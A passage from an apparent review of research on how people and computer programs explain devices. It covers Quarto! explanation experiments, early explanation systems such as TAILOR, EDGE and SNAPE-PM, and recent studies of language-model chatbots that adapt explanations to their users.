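It is even less clear that asking the questions caused the learning. The listeners knew there would be a test on the names. Someone who took the test seriously would ask for more names and also try harder to remember them, so asking and learning would be correlated even if asking did nothing. The test also required very little understanding. A person can match the word "okapi" to a picture of one without knowing anything else about the animal. Fisher writes in the dissertation that test performance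 was related to the types and number of questions, but this somewhat overstates the evidence, which is a single correlation out of 12.

Fisher also cites a 2008 tutoring study by Michelene Chi, Marguerite Roy and Robert Hausmann, in which students learned more when they and their tutors covered more of the steps in a problem. This gives some further support for treating coverage as a sign of a good explanation, at least in physics-style problem solving where every step matters. But the finding is again a correlation, and students who already understand more can also say more.

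There is good evidence that active listeners get longer and more detailed explanations, but only weak evidence that they learn more from them, because of how researchers designed the studies. To control how much the listener said, they used trained listeners who already knew the game and so had nothing to learn. In the tests of learning, listeners could ask whatever they liked, so the keen ones may have done better for other reasons.

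An experiment could avoid both problems by using listeners who don't know the game and telling a random half of them to ask nothing. Everyone would then play Quarto! against the same opponent. If the listeners who could ask questions played better, it could be because they had asked or because they had heard more. To find out which, the researchers could show recordings of the explanations to new people, who can't ask anything. If the people who watch conversations with questions play better than those who watch conversations without them, then much of the benefit comes from what the explainer added in reply, and a listener who asks nothing could get it by hearing someone else's questions answered.

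## Which explanations leave listeners able to use the device?

To find out whether a listener could play after an explanation, researchers have to control what listeners hear and then test them, because counting what people say doesn't show this. Terfloth and colleagues did both in *Bridging the Dual Nature* (2026). They trained explainers to talk mostly about Architecture, mostly about Relevance, or about how the two connect.

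### Three ways to explain the same game

None of the 104 listeners, all university students, had played Quarto! before. Five student assistants acted as confederates and explained the game without a script. They had taken a half-hour workshop on the dual nature theory and practised in pilot sessions. Each of them explained in all three ways, so one gifted explainer couldn't raise the scores of just one group.

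As in the earlier studies, the game was not in the room, and explainers had to prepare the listener to win it. Each conversation ended when the listener had no more questions and the explainer had nothing to add. Coders then categorized what was said without knowing which group each conversation belonged to.

| | Architecture group | Relevance group | Linked group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listeners tested | 36 | 35 | 33 |
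| Explainer's utterances about Architecture | 72% | 26% | 44% |
| Explainer's utterances about Relevance | 6% | 57% | 39% |
| Average length of conversation | 4 min 26 s | 8 min 34 s | 7 min 35 s |

Explainers in the linked group were told to cover Architecture and Relevance about equally and to point out how the game's design opens up or limits a player's strategy. Listing the pieces' four traits is Architecture, and warning a player to think hard before handing over a piece is Relevance. A linking statement uses the traits to explain the warning: "Any one of a piece's four traits can complete a row, so before you give me a piece, check all four against every row that already has three."

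Suppose a Quarto board has three tall pieces in a row and three hollow pieces in a column, with one empty square left in each line and no other trait shared by the pieces in either. A player can now safely hand over only a piece that is both short and solid, and just four of the 16 pieces are. A listener who heard only the warning would know to be careful but not what to look for. One who heard only the rules could work out which pieces are safe, but might not think to until the opponent calls "Quarto!". A listener who heard the linking statement would know both what to check and when.

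### How the researchers tested understanding

After the explanation, listeners filled in a questionnaire. For comprehension, they agreed or disagreed with 25 statements, 13 about Architecture and 12 about Relevance. A made-up example of a false statement is "Two of the 16 pieces look exactly alike." For enabledness, they answered six multiple-choice questions about pictures of games in progress. One such question could show the board with the tall row and the hollow column, along with four pieces, and ask which piece the player can safely hand over.

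Terfloth and colleagues predicted that the Architecture group would do better than the Relevance group on comprehension but worse on enabledness. They expected the linked group to do better than both groups on both measures.

Most of the expected results did not occur. The three groups did not differ significantly on comprehension (p = .500). The Architecture and Relevance groups also did about equally well on enabledness, even though the Architecture group had heard almost nothing about strategy.

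The linked group, however, scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on enabledness than the other two groups combined (p = .030, so chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 3% of the time). Based on the paper's rank test, a randomly chosen listener from the linked group would score higher than one from the other two groups about 63% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

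### Did it make no difference what listeners heard?

The most surprising finding is that the Architecture and Relevance groups had similar results, even though their explanations had so little in common. Terfloth and colleagues suggest that listeners may have worked out one aspect of the game from the other. This is plausible, since McCarthy and colleagues found something similar when they taught people either the function or the mechanism of a device. The Relevance group had also heard a fair amount about the pieces and rules.

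But the test was poorly suited to finding a difference. When the researchers developed the questionnaire, the statements about Architecture and those about Relevance did not separate into two kinds of knowledge, so they combined both sets into a single comprehension score. The study therefore couldn't check whether people who heard mostly about the pieces knew more about them, as one would expect. If the Architecture group did better on one set of statements and worse on the other, the differences would cancel out.

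The researchers also report ceiling effects: many listeners got some of the questions right whatever they had heard. With about 35 people in each group, a study like this would miss a real difference of half a standard deviation nearly half the time. It would be safer to say that the study found no difference between the two groups than to call them equivalent, as the paper does.

### How solid is the advantage of linked explanations?

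The three groups did not differ significantly in enabledness when compared all at once (p = .087). A significant difference appeared only when the researchers pooled the Architecture and Relevance groups. They describe this comparison as planned, since their theory contrasts linked explanations with one-sided ones. That is a fair reason, and a comparison aimed at one prediction is more sensitive than a general one. But they also justify the pooling by the two groups' similar results, which they could know only after seeing the data.

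Pooling also changes the claim. Terfloth and colleagues predicted that linked explanations would beat each one-sided kind, but the pooled test shows only that they beat the two taken together. The linked group's advantage over the Relevance group alone was significant before correction for multiple comparisons (p = .020) but not quite significant afterwards (p = .064). Its advantage over the Architecture group alone was not significant even without correction (p = .156). The paper's discussion section nevertheless describes the linked group as significantly better than either.

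The result is also fragile, because its significance depends on excluding two people out of 106. Both failed an attention check, a question that catches participants who aren't reading. With them included, the advantage is no longer significant (p = .111), though judging by the printed statistics it would still be about a third of a standard deviation. Terfloth and colleagues report both analyses and defend the exclusion. The two people's answers made the questionnaire look much more consistent than it otherwise did, which can happen when someone clicks through in a fixed pattern. Excluding people who fail such a check is common practice and seems right here.

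The six enabledness questions didn't measure a single ability well. Their reliability was .49 on a scale where 1 is perfect, which suggests that about half of the variation in scores was noise. The researchers argue that noise tends to make differences look smaller, so the true effect is probably larger than the one they measured. This is correct on average across many studies. But a single small study with noisy scores can also overestimate the effect, and studies that do are the most likely to reach statistical significance. A rough calculation from the group sizes gives a range of about 0.04 to 0.88 standard deviations for the true effect, so it could be large or close to zero.

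Such gaps are hard to interpret. In *Investigating Co-Constructive Behavior of Large Language Models in Explanation Dialogues*, Fichtel, Spliethöver and colleagues (2025) gave a version of the same test to people who had learned Quarto! from a chatbot working under one of two sets of instructions. Average comprehension was almost identical, at 73% and 74%. Average enabledness was 60% with one set of instructions and 66% with the other, a gap of about 0.3 standard deviations that was not statistically significant. The gap may have been chance, or a real effect that five questions were too few to confirm.

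The explanations also differed in length. Listeners in the linked group had about three minutes more than those in the Architecture group, and extra time could improve scores. Terfloth and colleagues point out that the Relevance group's explanations were at least as long as the linked ones but did not bring the same benefit, so time alone can't account for the benefit. However, the linked and Architecture groups differed in both time and content, so comparing them can't separate the two effects.

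### Was it the links?

Even if the advantage is real, the links may not have caused it, because the linked group was also the only one to hear plenty about both sides of the game. If shares of utterances roughly match shares of time, that group heard about 3.4 minutes of Architecture and 2.9 minutes of Relevance. The Architecture group heard 3.2 minutes of Architecture but only about 15 seconds of Relevance, while the Relevance group heard almost five minutes of Relevance but only 2.2 minutes of Architecture. Listeners may just need to hear enough about each side, and may be able to make the connections themselves.

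The coding can't settle this, because it sorted each short stretch of talk into Architecture, Relevance, both or neither. It confirmed that the linked explanations were balanced, but it didn't count statements linking the two. The "both" category doesn't measure these statements either, since one of its examples is a remark that Quarto! resembles Connect Four. That category covered less than half a percent of the explainers' talk in every group.

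The researchers counted how often each conversation switched between Architecture and Relevance, because frequent switching might be a sign of linking. Listeners whose conversations switched more often did not score significantly higher on any measure. Explainers in the linked group followed the usual habit of starting with Architecture, devoting 81% of the first third of the explanation to it on average, but those who devoted more didn't have more successful listeners. With only 33 conversations, the study could have missed anything short of a fairly strong relationship.

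Terfloth and colleagues conclude that what matters is whether an explainer connects the two sides meaningfully, rather than how often or in what order the topics come up. They may be right, since an explainer can switch constantly without linking anything ("Some pieces are hollow. Be careful near the end. The board has 16 squares."). But their explanation of the benefit depends on connections that nobody measured. A fourth group could test this explanation by hearing as much Architecture and Relevance as the linked group, but in two separate halves with no links between them. If that group did just as well on the pictures of games, the links would be unnecessary.

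Explainers may not make such links unprompted. The student assistants needed training, and Terfloth and colleagues doubt that people make them intuitively, but leave the question open.

The content also seemed to affect what listeners talked about. In the last two thirds of the conversation, listeners in the Architecture group kept more to Architecture than listeners in the other groups. Terfloth and colleagues think that once an explainer introduces Relevance, it has a lasting effect on how listeners take part. A simpler explanation is that listeners respond to whatever the explainer is talking about at the time. Telling these apart would require an explainer to talk about strategy early on and then drop it.

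### Learning to work a control panel

The Quarto! study tested what people could do with a game on paper. In the early 1980s, Kieras and Bovair, two psychologists at the University of Arizona, had tested whether knowing how a device works helps people operate it. In *The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device* (1983; journal article 1984), the task was to make one of four lights flash on a panel with a power switch, a three-position selector and two buttons.

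Twenty people learned the steps by rote. Another 20 first read an explanation with a diagram and had to answer every quiz question about it correctly. According to the explanation, the panel fired the phasers of the Starship Enterprise. The switch let power into a booster, which fed two stores of energy called accumulators. The selector determined which accumulator could supply the phasers, and each accumulator had its own firing button. Both groups then received the same training in ten procedures, two for normal operation and eight for malfunctions.

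People who had read the explanation learned each procedure in 194 seconds on average, compared with 270 for those who hadn't. Over three later tests, they carried out 80% of the procedures correctly, compared with 67%. Some procedures contained unnecessary steps. When tested a week later, the people who had read the explanation skipped these steps about half the time, and the others about a sixth of the time.

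The explanation had drawbacks too. It took 19 minutes to learn and saved less than 13 minutes of training, so it would save time overall only for someone who kept using the panel. People who had read it were also more likely to decide, wrongly, that the device couldn't work and give up without pressing a firing button. Kieras and Bovair take this as evidence that the explanation did more than motivate people, since a general boost in motivation would be unlikely to cause more errors of one particular kind.

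In a second experiment, ten people had to work out the procedures for themselves while thinking aloud. The five who had read the explanation needed 7.4 actions on average to first make the light flash, and the method they chose required at least seven. Of the five who hadn't read it, four found a method that takes only five actions, but they needed 26 on average to find it. They tried combinations, suspected the experimenter of tricking them and got frustrated. After enough practice, they became about as efficient as the others. The explanation spared people much of the trial and error but didn't lead them to better procedures.

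### Which facts about the mechanism helped

The explanation had combined a story, the reasons for each component, some general principles, and a description of which control affects what. Kieras (1984), in *A Simulation Model for Procedure Inference From a Mental Model*, separated these in an experiment with 30 people. Half the texts used the Star Trek story and, independently, half described how the controls connected to the components. The table shows the average number of actions people needed to work out a procedure.

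| | No story | Star Trek story |
|---|---|---|
| Controls not explained | 24.3 | 17.7 |
| Controls explained | 6.3 | 6.3 |

The plain text about the controls left out the phasers and the reasons for each component, and it used uninformative names for the parts, such as "buffer" and "pulser". People who read it did just as well as those who also had the story. The useful information was which control sits on which power path. Kieras also wrote a computer program that could work out the procedures from only the connections and some general rules about how power flows.

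The text with the story but without the controls is the most interesting for the dual nature theory. It was about as long as the others and came with its own diagram and quiz. It described an invented physics of energy rings and gave purposes for the design. For instance, the storage vessel was compact because energy had to leave it within a few trillionths of a second. That sentence links Architecture to Relevance because it explains a part's construction in terms of what the weapon has to do, but it doesn't help someone operate a selector and two buttons. People who read this text did somewhat better than those who read nothing about the device, but the difference was not significant. With only five people in each of these two groups, a modest benefit could have gone unnoticed.

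Linking a device's structure to its purpose is therefore probably not enough to make someone able to use it. The explanation also has to tell the person, or let them infer, something they can do. "While the selector is in neutral, no power gets to the phasers" does this, because someone who wants the phasers to fire can infer that the selector has to move. So does the advice to check a piece's four traits against every row of three. Kieras and Bovair state more generally that knowledge of how a device works helps to the extent that it lets the user infer what to do.

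On this view, a fact about the mechanism can be superficial and still be useful. Nobody needed to know how an accumulator stores energy. People don't need to know the mechanism of some devices at all. Kieras and Bovair give the telephone as an example, since almost everyone can use one without any idea of the switching network behind it. They expect knowledge of the mechanism to be most useful when a device is new or faulty, when someone wants to do something unusual with it, or when they have forgotten the steps.

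This principle could also explain why the Architecture group in the Quarto! study did no worse than the Relevance group. The rules of a game already describe what players can do, so a listener who knows them and wants to win can infer a good deal of strategy. But a listener who learns how a sewing machine's hook and bobbin work still can't infer which lever to press.

The two lines of research are not directly comparable. Kieras and Bovair's participants read a text until they had mastered it, whereas the Quarto! listeners heard an explanation once and could ask questions. The control panel was also close to an ideal device for knowledge of the mechanism to help with, because it had a few hidden parts, a single goal and a direct route from the diagram to the buttons. But the effect of that knowledge was much larger than the effect in the Quarto! study, and the researchers measured it by watching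 people operate the device.

### Learning about a model from one's own data

Acting on an explanation can include objecting to the system it describes. *Learning Machine Learning with Personal Data Helps Stakeholders Ground Advocacy Arguments* (Register and Ko, 2020) compared three ways of teaching beginners two basics of machine learning: linear regression, which fits a straight line to data to make predictions, and gradient descent, which improves the line in small steps that each reduce the error. One group got only the facts, as in a brochure, another learned with a hypothetical person's data, and the third learned with their own data.

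Learners then wrote letters complaining about badly performing systems that might affect them in real life. Those who had learned with their own data were better at basing their arguments on how machine learning works. For example, a learner might argue that a line fitted to data from full-time workers will misjudge someone who works part-time, rather than just call the decision unfair.

This study came six years before the one on linked explanations, and Terfloth and colleagues cite it as support for combining the two sides. They treat the personal data as added Relevance and the better letters as a sign of greater agency. The comparison is useful here because both groups learned about the mechanism through an example, but one group saw their own data and the other saw a stranger's.

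The result could have other causes, though. People may pay more attention to a lesson about themselves. They also know their own circumstances, so they can notice when a prediction about them is wrong and look for the cause, which they can't easily do for a hypothetical person. The letters were hypothetical too, and Register and Ko judged them by how well the arguments drew on the mechanism. A bank employee who received such a letter might give more weight to a missing payslip than to those arguments.

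## Can a machine explain the way people do?

The student assistants who explained Quarto! in three different ways needed little training, because they already knew how to talk to people. A computer program has no such experience, so its designers have to work out how it should choose what to say and what to do when the listener gets confused. Two programs from the 1980s handled these problems with methods based on studies of how people explain devices.

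### Parts for experts, processes for beginners

At Columbia University, the computer scientist Cécile Paris built TAILOR, a program that wrote short descriptions of devices such as telephones. To decide what the program should say, she studied descriptions of devices in adult and children's encyclopedias, school textbooks and two car manuals, one for mechanics and one for novices (*Tailoring Object Descriptions to a User's Level of Expertise*, 1988).

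The texts for knowledgeable readers mostly described a device part by part. Collier's Encyclopedia says that a telephone handset consists of a receiver and a transmitter, then describes what each contains. The texts for children and novices mostly followed the process that makes the device work. Britannica Junior begins with sound waves striking a metal disc in the transmitter, and follows the vibration through a box of carbon grains and along the wire to another disc in the receiver. It describes a part only when the process reaches it.

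Earlier programs had given beginners and experts different amounts of detail, but Paris concluded that the two groups need different kinds of information. Someone who knows how a type of device generally works can infer from a list of its parts what they do together, but a beginner can't.

TAILOR stored facts about roughly 120 objects, including their parts and which events caused which. It also had a short record of which objects the user knew and whether they understood basic concepts such as electricity. If the user knew the device, the general kind of device it was, or at least half of its important parts, TAILOR described it by its parts. Otherwise it described the chain of causes that made the device work. It then made the same check for each part.

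Suppose the user knows about loudspeakers but not microphones. A telephone has two main working parts, a transmitter (a kind of microphone) and a receiver (a kind of loudspeaker). Because the user knows about one of them, TAILOR starts by listing the parts. When it reaches the transmitter, it switches to explaining the process. Sound waves from a voice make a diaphragm vibrate, and the vibration varies the current. TAILOR describes the receiver in a single line, as a loudspeaker with a small aluminium diaphragm.

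Both kinds of description are mainly about Architecture, although TAILOR also described what parts were for. Paris assumed that every user wanted to understand how the device worked and set aside goals such as buying or repairing it, so the program adapted only to what users knew.

People explaining Quarto! to complete beginners start with the parts, even though Paris found this pattern in texts for experts. This may be because a board game has no hidden process to follow, since the pieces do nothing until somebody moves them.

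The evidence for the rule is thin. Children's encyclopedias differ from adult ones in more than their readers' knowledge, since they also have to keep a child interested. The paper reports no test of whether anyone understood TAILOR's descriptions better. Somebody had to enter what the user knew, because the program did not work it out. After each description, TAILOR treated the objects it had covered as known to the user.

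### A program that people could interrupt

Alison Cawsey's program EDGE, from the University of Edinburgh, explained simple electronic circuits and let the user interrupt. Cawsey based it on analyses of people explaining things face to face (*Generating Explanatory Discourse*, 1989). Carberry's *Explanation and Interaction*, a review of Cawsey's book of the same name, reports that explanations of circuits had much the same content whether or not the listener could take part. That made it reasonable to plan the content separately from the conversation. *Generating Interactive Explanations* (Cawsey, 1991) describes a program with these two levels of planning.

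This finding doesn't fit well with the much less detailed explanations of Quarto! that Fisher's nearly silent listeners got. Explainers may have less choice about what to include when they describe circuits.

EDGE chose its content with a set of rules. Each rule gave one way to explain something, when it applied, and the background the user needed first. EDGE left out any background that, by its estimates, the user already had. These estimates started as a stereotype based on how expert the user said he was, much as human explainers start from a person's age or profession. His answers then changed the estimates for particular concepts and for his general level, and those changes altered the estimates for everything else. When an estimate was uncertain, EDGE could ask him.

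*Repair Work in Human-Computer Dialogue* (Cawsey and Raudaskoski, 1990) gives examples about a circuit that detects light. In one, the EDGE system has just named the circuit's two components when the user asks what a light-dependent resistor is. EDGE answers, says "Anyway", and goes on to explain how the resistor behaves, because the user has already brought that component up.

In another example, the user just types "Huh?". EDGE has a record of everything it assumed he knew, so it looks for an assumption that might have been wrong. It asks whether he knows what sort of circuit a light detector is. When he says no, EDGE tells him it is a kind of potential divider. This is a sensible way to deal with a listener who is too confused to form a question, and a human explainer without such a record has to guess.

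The program also limited users to one- or two-word commands, or to menus in an earlier version, and EDGE replied by filling in ready-made sentences. Cawsey tested it on people who wanted explanations of four circuits, mainly to find out what to improve. Cooper, in *Book reviews* (1994), writes that Cawsey criticized the program harshly and listed many shortcomings that users had noticed. The trial can't show whether people learned more from EDGE than they would have from a page of text.

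### A partner model made of probabilities

EDGE tracked what the user knew, but an explainer may also want to know whether the user is tired or has stopped paying attention. SNAPE-PM, a program from Bielefeld University that explains Quarto! in writing, estimates these too. Its partner model has five kinds of belief (Robrecht, Kowalski and Kopp, 2025, *SNAPE-PM*).

| What the program estimates | Meaning | Main evidence |
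|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | How well the listener understands each fact about Quarto! | Reactions to that fact, and what the program has said about it |
| Expertise | Experience with board games in general | Positive reactions |
| Cognitive load | How hard the explanation is straining working memory | Typing more slowly and deleting more than usual |
| Attentiveness | Whether the listener is taking in the messages | How often the listener reacts at all |
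| Cooperativeness | Willingness to speak up | Typed questions and comments |

The listener can click a happy or an unhappy smiley, type something, or do nothing. A positive reaction raises the program's estimate of how well he understands the last fact, and a negative one lowers it. The program assigns probabilities to a low, medium or high level for each of the other four, and updates them after every turn.

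It does so with Bayes' rule, which weights each possibility by how well it predicts what just happened. For expertise $e$ and a positive reaction, the rule is

$$P(e \mid \text{positive}) = \frac{P(\text{positive} \mid e)\,P(e)}{\sum_{e'} P(\text{positive} \mid e')\,P(e')}$$

The probabilities in this example are made up. The program starts with no firm estimate of the listener's expertise, and experts are more likely than beginners to click the happy smiley.

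| Expertise | Belief before | Chance of a happy click | Product | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Medium | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| High | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.24 | 0.48 |

The products add up to 0.50, and dividing each by 0.50 gives the last column. If low counts as 0, medium as 0.5 and high as 1, the estimated expertise rises from 0.50 to 0.68. If the listener had not clicked, the same arithmetic would have lowered it to 0.32. Unlike this example, the real program links the estimates to one another and lets them drift between turns.

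An expert who sees no need to click will therefore look like a beginner. When Robrecht and colleagues ran the program with simulated listeners, it gave an average expertise of 0.79 to a knowledgeable listener who reacted a lot, but only 0.61 to a board-game expert who often stayed silent.

If the listener has been speaking up, the program treats his silence as a sign that he is following. If he has hardly said anything, it treats the silence as a sign that he may have missed the message.

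### How the program picks its next move

After each update, the program decides whether to introduce a new fact, go back over an old one or answer a question, and how to put it. It can state a new fact plainly ("your opponent picks your next piece") or compare it with another game ("in chess you choose which piece to move, but here your opponent chooses for you"). It predicts the listener's understanding after each option from his estimated expertise $E$ and the fact's complexity $c$, which runs from 1 to 3:

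$$\text{plain} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{0.5\,E}{c}\right) \qquad \text{comparison} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{E^2}{c}\right)$$

In this example, the chess comparison and the plain statement tie at 0.63 for the simplest facts when expertise is 0.50, the value before the update. The comparison is better after the happy click (0.73 against 0.67), and the plain statement is better after silence (0.58 against 0.55).

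Other estimates affect the choice too. If the listener hasn't understood a fact and attentiveness is 0.6, the program gives a paraphrase an 80% chance of being understood but an example only 60%, so it tends to paraphrase for distracted listeners. Cognitive load limits how much it says at once. At a load of 0.6, it can include two simple facts or one of medium complexity.

The best next sentence also depends on what comes after it, so the program plans ahead. It treats the explanation as a Markov decision process, a standard way to describe a series of choices by the possible situations, the moves available in each, the chance that a move changes the situation, and a reward. It tries out many continuations and picks the move that leads to the best ones. The reward for introducing a fact is higher if the listener seems to understand the facts it depends on, and the reward for going back over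 a fact is higher if that fact is close to the current topic. Because the chances depend on the partner model, the program sets up the problem again after every reaction from the listener. To keep this fast, it plans within one block of related facts at a time, an idea its designers took from the recordings Fisher and colleagues had analysed.

All of this adaptation follows rules that the designers wrote. For instance, the formulas assume that comparisons help experts and confuse beginners. If that assumption is wrong, a more accurate estimate of expertise would only make the program choose the worse sentence more consistently.

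The partner model also doesn't represent what the listener wants. If he is mainly interested in strategy, SNAPE-PM detects this only when he asks a question. It also can't generate questions about how much he knows about board games, as EDGE could have done about circuits.

### Did people understand the game better?

*Generation and evaluation of adaptive explanations based on dynamic partner-modeling* (2026) reports an online study in which 199 people learned Quarto! from one of three versions of the program. The full version worked as described above. A knowledge-only version tracked which facts the listener understood but kept its estimates of expertise, load, attentiveness and cooperativeness fixed. The baseline stated each fact once, in plain sentences, and accepted no reactions from the listener. Everyone then answered 32 questions about the game, including some about what to do in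 a given position.

People given the full version scored significantly higher than those given the baseline on both general (p = .028) and deep understanding (p = .036). The knowledge-only version did not differ significantly from the baseline on either measure (p = .194 and p = .238). The paper concludes that the broader partner model helps.

This doesn't follow, because the full version did not differ significantly from the knowledge-only version either. By a rough calculation from the published statistics, the full version scored about 0.46 standard deviations above the baseline on general understanding, and the knowledge-only version about 0.32. A gap of 0.14 between groups of about 66 people could easily be chance. The two versions also needed almost the same number of turns, 146 and 147 on average, although the paper describes the full version as more efficient.

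The advantage over the baseline is better supported, though it has several possible causes. The baseline took only 80 turns. People who used the other two versions saw facts repeated, could get their questions answered, and had something to do besides read. Any of these might have raised their scores even if the program had repeated facts at random. Showing some people a replay of another person's conversation would help isolate the effect of adaptation, since they would get the same number of turns without it.

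Participants didn't rate the three explanations differently overall. Those who could react felt more in control but found the explanation less consistent than the baseline. One reason may be that the program sometimes interpreted a question correctly but explained something else first, because it estimated that the listener lacked the background for the answer. A human explainer might do that too, but would probably tell the listener that the answer was coming.

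SNAPE-PM may be most useful as a research tool. A programmer can switch off its estimate of whether the listener is paying attention and see what changes, whereas a human explainer can't stop noticing this on request. The 2026 study switched off four estimates at once. Switching them off one at a time, with more people, would show whether any of them matters.

### What language models do when asked to explain

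Few people will ever learn anything from SNAPE-PM, because it explains only one board game. More than a billion people use AI, and a chatbot built on a language model will explain Quarto!, a circuit or a telephone to anyone who asks. Nobody wrote a partner model for the chatbot, so researchers have to study its behaviour to see whether it checks what people understand and adapts its explanations.

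Fichtel and colleagues had a chatbot explain the board game Quarto!, sleep or black holes to 277 people. They told one version only to act as an explainer and instructed the other to monitor the user's understanding and adapt its help to it. The second version asked about prior knowledge and checked understanding more often, and people responded by giving more feedback and explaining more themselves. They also rated it as more co-constructive, at 4.1 out of 5 compared with 3.7.

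However, they didn't understand more. Across the three topics, average comprehension was 75% with both versions, and average enabledness was 67% with the plain instructions and 70% with the detailed ones. With the detailed instructions, more people did very well and more did badly. Fichtel and colleagues suggest that the checking helped only some users. People who explained more themselves tended to score higher, but the correlation was weak, and people who already understand a topic find it easier to explain.

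The lack of benefit may be because the chatbot was better at asking questions than at using the answers. In 14 conversations, users of the version with detailed instructions signalled that they hadn't understood. On an index based on long words and long sentences, its next explanations were about 15% simpler for sleep and black holes but 38% more complex for Quarto!. These averages mean little because the results varied so much between conversations. Longer sentences also aren't always worse, since adding "because your opponent picks your piece" lengthens a sentence but may be what the user was missing.

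The chatbot ran on Llama 3.1, a 2024 model far weaker than today's best. Current models might well make better use of an answer. But the study found that people can rate a chatbot as more responsive without learning more from it, so studies of newer models that only ask users what they think may not show whether those users learned more.

Fichtel and colleagues had to tell the chatbot to check. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (2025) examined what assistants do without such instructions, using logs of ordinary conversations. It looked for grounding, the work people do to make sure they have understood each other. Assistants rarely asked for clarification, and users had to rephrase and correct more than people do with a human assistant. The human conversations came from a collection in which one person helps another with tasks such as booking a hotel, which the helper can't do without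 a date. This may account for some of the difference, since a chatbot can always produce an explanation of black holes without asking anything.

*Informal Learning Emerges in Everyday Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), a more recent study of everyday logs, found that users contributed more of their own reasoning in conversations where the assistant supported their thinking. This held for all six kinds of task it examined. Feedback and explanations had the most consistent link with users' reasoning, while the link for questions depended more on the task. It is hard to tell which caused which, because an assistant can give feedback only to someone who has already tried something, and a person who shares a draft or a half-finished solution was probably going to think hard anyway.

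### Asking what the user knows

Computer experts gave better advice when they saw a layperson's rating of their own knowledge, so an assistant could begin by asking for one. *Clarify User Expertise* (2026) describes assistants that ask how expert a user is and tailor their answers. Its main experiments use language models to play the users, along with some human volunteers. Simulated users are cheap and are a fair way to test whether a program changes its behaviour at all, but they are much less useful for testing whether an explanation works, because a model playing a beginner may already understand the answer.

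An assistant could also use earlier messages to work out what someone knows. *Can AI Guess What You Know?* (2026) compares seven models on this task, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Human experts are a low standard to compare them against, as the advisers who accepted false ratings showed.

Asking questions may also have a drawback. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) note that assistants increasingly ask clarifying questions before they answer, and test how this affects users. The 180 participants made everyday decisions, such as choosing earbuds or an apartment, with an assistant's help. Half of them first answered two questions about their preferences, and the assistant's answers respected those preferences. Every participant received one good answer and two that broke a requirement in the instructions, for example by recommending something over budget.

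People who had answered questions felt better understood and were more satisfied. They also spent less time checking the assistant's answers and more often accepted them unchanged, even when they contained mistakes. They were especially likely to accept a mistake in a part of the decision that the assistant had asked about. Making fewer changes is partly reasonable, because an answer that fits a person's preferences needs fewer. But that doesn't justify accepting an answer that breaks a stated requirement, and the questions gave no evidence that the assistant had got the requirements right.

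The researchers had prepared the answers in advance, and choosing earbuds is different from learning how something works. Still, the same thing could plausibly happen with explanations. If a chatbot asks someone "have you played chess before?", they may assume that the explanation that follows suits them, and blame themselves when they get lost. If they then ask fewer questions, the chatbot loses its best evidence of what they don't understand.

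### Putting a partner model in front of a language model

Some researchers combine the two approaches, using an explicit model of the user to choose the kind of explanation and a language model to write it. *Mind the Prompt* (Vázquez, Evangelidis and colleagues, 2026) describes COMPASS, in which a decision process estimates the user's attention and understanding, much as SNAPE-PM does. It uses these estimates to choose the explanation's tone, level of detail and structure, then passes those choices as instructions to a language model such as GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. In one example, the system explains a plan for robots and a human worker on a building site, with different versions for robotics experts, finance staff and people with no technical background.

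This gives the language model something that people can inspect and correct. If the explanations are too basic, a developer can check whether the system underestimated the user or the language model didn't follow its instructions, which is hard to tell with a chatbot alone. But the user study provides only early evidence, because its 32 participants mainly gave their impressions of different explanations. SNAPE-PM's results are also a reason to doubt that a richer model of the user will improve understanding by much.

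Any such system also needs a policy on who leads the conversation. *Contextualized Dynamic Explanations* (2026), a proposal for interactive explanations, leaves open when a system should lead and when it should follow the user's cues. But it recommends that the system stick to a goal set beforehand and treat questions that stray from it as out of scope. If the goal had been to teach the father to send a message, a system that followed this advice strictly might never have told him that messages are free.

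## Do the findings hold when the thing explained is an AI system?

Most of the findings about how people explain devices come from explanations of the board game Quarto!, and they may not carry over to AI systems. People may not know what an AI system is for, or may disagree about it, whereas everyone knows roughly what a board game is for. An explainer can learn every rule of Quarto! in ten minutes, but nobody fully understands how a large neural network works. People who ask about AI often want to know about one decision, such as a refused loan, rather than the whole system. The system may also be explaining itself, and its owner may gain from what users believe about it.

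Researchers have studied most of these differences, but mostly with different methods from those in the Quarto! experiments. Their evidence can show where the findings are likely to fail, but it can't replace repeating those experiments with an AI system.

### When people don't know what the system is for

Klowait, Erofeeva and colleagues (2024), in *Can AI explain AI?*, asked people to figure out one AI system with the help of another. The left side of the screen showed Artemis, a simulation in which hotdogs fall from the sky and cats try to dodge them. Cats that get hit die, and the most successful ones produce the next generation, so with the right settings the cats get better at dodging. Users could change four sliders, some with fairly clear names ("Population Size") and some with confusing ones ("Top K"). The right side showed Pythia, a chatbot built on GPT-4 that had information about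 Artemis's purpose and design. The study took place in 2023 with 77 participants, who had 10 to 20 minutes for the task.

One couple got stuck when the wife wondered whether the AI was playing for the hotdogs or the cats, a question no Quarto! player would need to ask. Her husband typed, "who do you want to be the winner?" Pythia replied that it had no preferences and that the aim was to watch the AI-controlled cats improve over the generations, not to find a winner. The wife read out the part about the cats and concluded that the AI plays for the cats.

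She was partly right, since an AI does control the cats. But the reply had explained the simulation's purpose, and she took from it only what seemed to answer her question. The couple also showed no clear sign of realising that the chatbot and the simulation were separate systems. People explaining Quarto! can skip the purpose because listeners already know what games are for. Artemis looked like a game, so the couple assumed that it had sides and a winner, and an explainer who started with the sliders would not have corrected that assumption. Starting with the parts may therefore not work as well for an unfamiliar AI system, though Klowait and colleagues did not compare different orders of explanation.

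Another pair wrongly thought that the "Reset" button locked in the slider settings, so they pressed it and then quickly moved the sliders to the values they wanted. The button returns the sliders to their default values and restarts the simulation. The pair agreed almost at once that it now worked, before anything on the screen could have shown this. In several other sessions, people decided that they could train the cats by moving the mouse or pressing the arrow keys, which had no effect.

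Somebody sitting next to them would probably have noticed the mistake and told them, much as the directors in the Lego experiment corrected builders whose workspace they could see. Pythia responded only to typed messages, usually after 10 to 30 seconds. People therefore had to suspect they were wrong before the chatbot could help them, and they had no reason to suspect this if their false theory seemed to work. A newer chatbot that could watch the screen and interrupt might have caught the mistake.

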